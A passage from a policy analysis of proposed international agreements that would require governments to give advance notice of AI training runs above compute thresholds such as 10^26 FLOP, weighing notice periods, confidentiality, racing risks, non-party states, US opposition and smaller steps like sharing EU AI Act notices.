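| Technology Stability Board | Not specified | Not specified | No, still a proposal |
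| UN Secretary-General's appeal | Not specified | Openness about incidents and near misses | No |
| MIRI draft | Yes, as part of prior approval | Continuing monitoring | Only if states adopted it |

### An illustrative treaty clause

The following clause is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It uses 10^26 FLOP because that figure already appears in California's and New York's laws.

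A treaty could, for example, require each party to notify a secretariat at least 60 days before the start of any training run expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP, if the run takes place on its territory or the developer has its headquarters there. This would include runs by the party's own agencies and armed forces. If a developer changed its plans too late for 60 days' notice, the party would have to notify the secretariat within five days of the change. The notice would have to give the expected compute and how the developer estimated it, the start and end dates, the developer's name and the location of each computing cluster. For military runs, the party could give only the approximate compute and the quarter in which training will start. The secretariat would have to keep the notice confidential, but within seven days it would tell the other parties the country, the quarter and the approximate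 compute. Those parties could send questions within the next 30 days, and the notifying party would have to answer within 15 days. The run could start after 60 days even if the parties disagreed. The parties would review the threshold every year and could change it by a two-thirds majority.

The trigger combines the expected crossing of a threshold, as in Article 52, with a deadline before the activity begins, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Secretariat would have to prove when training began and what the developer expected by then, but not when the developer first knew that the model would cross the threshold. The start of training is harder to date than a chemical shipment, because developers move gradually from small experiments to a full run. Unless the treaty defined the start carefully, a developer could describe the first weeks of training as an experiment.

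Sixty days before training is also early for a developer. If its government needs 15 days to forward the notice, the developer must file 75 days before training, when it may still be designing the model. A developer that waited until three weeks before training to settle its plan would have to delay the run by 54 days. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, renting 100,000 chips for that long would cost about $130 million, though the developer could use them for other work during the delay. Most developers would probably file a rough estimate early and correct it later, and the clause should allow that.

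The five-day rule for late changes also comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but for AI it creates a loophole. Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 chips, and on day 20 decides to extend it to 5 × 10^26. Its government notifies the Secretariat on day 25, the model passes the threshold of 10^26 on day 29, and the other parties hear by day 32. To close the loophole, the treaty could make the developer stop at 10^26 until 60 days after the notice, which would remove the advantage of planning a smaller run and extending it later.

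The compute estimate in the notice comes from EU practice, and the site, dates and responsible organisation come from chemical declarations. An expert can judge much of a chemical's danger from its name and quantity, but can infer much less about a model's abilities from its compute, and almost nothing about its use from the label "general-purpose". Negotiators could also ask for expected capabilities, but a developer can't forecast those reliably 60 days before training. The notice would therefore work best as a reason to ask further questions.

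Cluster locations would be the most sensitive item. They would let the Secretariat compare a notice with power use or satellite images, but they would also give a hostile government a list of targets. The worry about targeting would apply even among parties that had agreed to cooperate, because MIRI's draft provides for disrupting superintelligence projects if necessary.

The confidentiality rule resembles that of the chemical weapons body, which protects companies' business information. The rule would protect AI developers less well because there are so few of them. If only three companies in a country can afford a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a rival that knows the country, the size of the run and the quarter can probably guess which company it is. The Secretariat could avoid this by publishing only yearly totals, but other states would then get no warning about a particular model.

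Notices would also go to an expert secretariat, as in the chemical model, which could compare notices from many countries and ask technical questions without involving ministers. No such body exists for AI, so the treaty would have to create one or give the job to something like Canada's proposed board. The workload should be manageable at first, since Epoch AI's median projection implies almost 60 new notable models above 10^26 FLOP a year until 2030. Recruiting staff whom both the US and Chinese governments trusted with the notices would be much harder than funding their salaries.

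In the response procedure, forwarding, questions and answers take up to 52 of the 60 days, which leaves at least eight for a final discussion. The procedure resembles the rules on cross-border pollution, which give a neighbour time to object but no veto. But a country downstream from a paper mill knows roughly what it stands to lose, and can ask the builder to move the outlet or treat the waste. With a new AI model, other governments won't know in advance which of them it might harm or what changes to request.

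In practice, most countries would respond by warning their cyber-defence agencies and asking for access to test results. Small states may find that inadequate. When an interviewer at the Barbados summit asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether her government should be able to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, she said yes. A 60-day notice would give her time to plan for a dangerous model but not the power to block access to it.

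### Thresholds that age

A threshold written into a treaty would go out of date as quickly as one in a national law, so the illustrative clause provides for a yearly review. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a survey of treaty proposals, notes that Miotti and Wasil also wanted the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their threshold.

Review may be too slow even with a simplified procedure. In October 2018, after a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, earlier that year, three countries proposed adding agents of that kind to the Chemical Weapons Convention's most restricted list. The change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months later. At the recent pace, training compute for frontier language models would grow almost fifteenfold in that time. A two-thirds vote should be faster, but some governments would refuse to join a treaty that let others change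 their obligations.

A treaty could instead start with a low threshold, which can stay useful for longer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* finds that treaty proposals generally favour lower thresholds than existing laws do. MIRI's draft sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and lets the parties change the figure. A low threshold suits an agreement that bans large training runs, but if the treaty required only notice, the Secretariat would be swamped with reports of ordinary models.

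The parties would also have to agree on which compute to count. The same survey reports disagreement over whether to include post-training and the compute a model uses when answering. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of post-training would cross the threshold under the EU's method but stay below it if the treaty counted only pre-training. Countries using different methods could honestly report the same model differently.

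### Secrecy and racing

The United States and China would each worry about what the other could learn from its notices. A notice of a very large training run shows that a country has the chips, money and confidence to attempt it. MIRI acknowledges in its draft, which requires far more disclosure than notice alone, that verification could leak sensitive information.

Sealed notices would reduce this risk. Before training, a government could give the Secretariat a cryptographic fingerprint of its notice, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but would no longer match it if anyone changed the text. After training, the government would release the text so other states could confirm that it had written the notice on time. This would protect secrets and discourage false explanations, but it would give no early warning, so it could only supplement an ordinary notice.

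Notices might also speed up an AI race, depending on what the rival believed before. If China expected an American training run of 10^27 FLOP and learned that the largest would be 5 × 10^26, it might feel less pressure. If it expected 10^26, the same notice could persuade it to spend more. Withholding notices also carries a risk, because a government that hears nothing may plan for the worst.

A rival given 60 days' notice could move existing chips to a larger run or release a model early, though it wouldn't have time to build a matching cluster from nothing. The notice would reassure the rival only if the rival believed it, and a government that wanted a head start could understate its plans. An agreement that capped training would reduce the problem, because notices would then show that everyone was staying below the same limit. Without a cap, a notice duty between rivals could make competition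 worse in some years and calm it in others, and nobody has tested which would be more common.

### States outside the treaty

Developers in a country that refused to join could go ahead with their training runs while other countries delayed theirs. This is a serious problem for a ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

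A notice duty is less vulnerable because it lets the parties keep training. At most it delays them by the waiting period, and a developer that files early isn't delayed at all. The treaty can also cover some developers from countries that haven't joined if they sell in countries that have, as Article 52 covers American companies that plan to sell models in the EU. Macron told the Barbados summit that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of market access. A group of countries could make notice a condition too.

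Conditions on market access wouldn't reach every model. A developer could keep its best model for internal use or sell it only at home, and foreign militaries can train models without the EU's permission. Companies might also leave a smaller country's market rather than comply. The method works best when large economies apply it to commercial models, which covers much of what the EU already regulates.

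### American opposition

Most of the companies that would have to give notice are based in the United States, whose government opposes international regulation. While the 20 countries were calling for stronger oversight in September, the US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement Trump reached with company executives that month as mainly self-regulation.

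European officials hope this will change. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU has so far failed to win Trump over, but that it renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress would take time.

The United States can join a treaty only if the president submits it to the Senate and two-thirds of the senators present approve it (67 if all 100 attend), so control of Congress isn't enough. A president could instead sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor could easily withdraw from it, much as Trump revoked Biden's reporting order. A domestic notice law would be easier to pass. If the president signs it, it needs only a simple majority in each chamber, though in practice the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. That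 law would also provide the notices that a later treaty would need.

The US administration that rejected calls for regulation also agreed to an incident channel with China, which suggests that it objects less to exchanging information with a rival than to accepting rules from an international body. A direct exchange between the two governments may therefore be more likely to win American support than a UN secretariat.

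### Smaller steps

Mutual recognition would be the least demanding step. Countries with notice laws would accept one another's forms, so a company that had notified the AI Office could send the same document to Canada or Britain if they passed similar laws. This would save companies work and make it easier for other countries to adopt a notice duty. But it wouldn't give governments any new information, and the EU's form is so short that a country wanting training dates or cluster locations would still have to ask for them.

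Sharing existing notices would do more for early warning. The EU is the obvious place to start because many American developers already have to notify it. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. If a developer settled its plan 21 days before training, took the full 14 days to notify the AI Office, and the office took five more to forward the notice, partner countries would hear two days before the run began, or sooner if the developer filed promptly.

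Companies might object that they gave the information only to the European Commission. The Commission could respond by sharing it only with countries that protect it equally well and by telling each company who would receive its notice. Each additional recipient would still raise the chance of a leak, so it makes sense to begin with two or three governments that have AI testing institutes and could use the warning.

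Regional groups, such as the Nordic and Baltic countries, could jointly ask the AI Office for regular figures on the number of large models that companies had reported to it. The Nordic and Baltic countries have few large developers, so they would have little information of their own to exchange. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

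The incident channel is the natural starting point for the United States and China. Officials could first agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. Each quarter, each country could then tell the other the approximate size of the largest civilian training run it expects in the next six months. This would reveal far less than a notice for each model, and each side could compare the figure with its own intelligence. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to develop a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Several quarters of these exchanges would also show whether the two sides could trust each other with more detailed notices.
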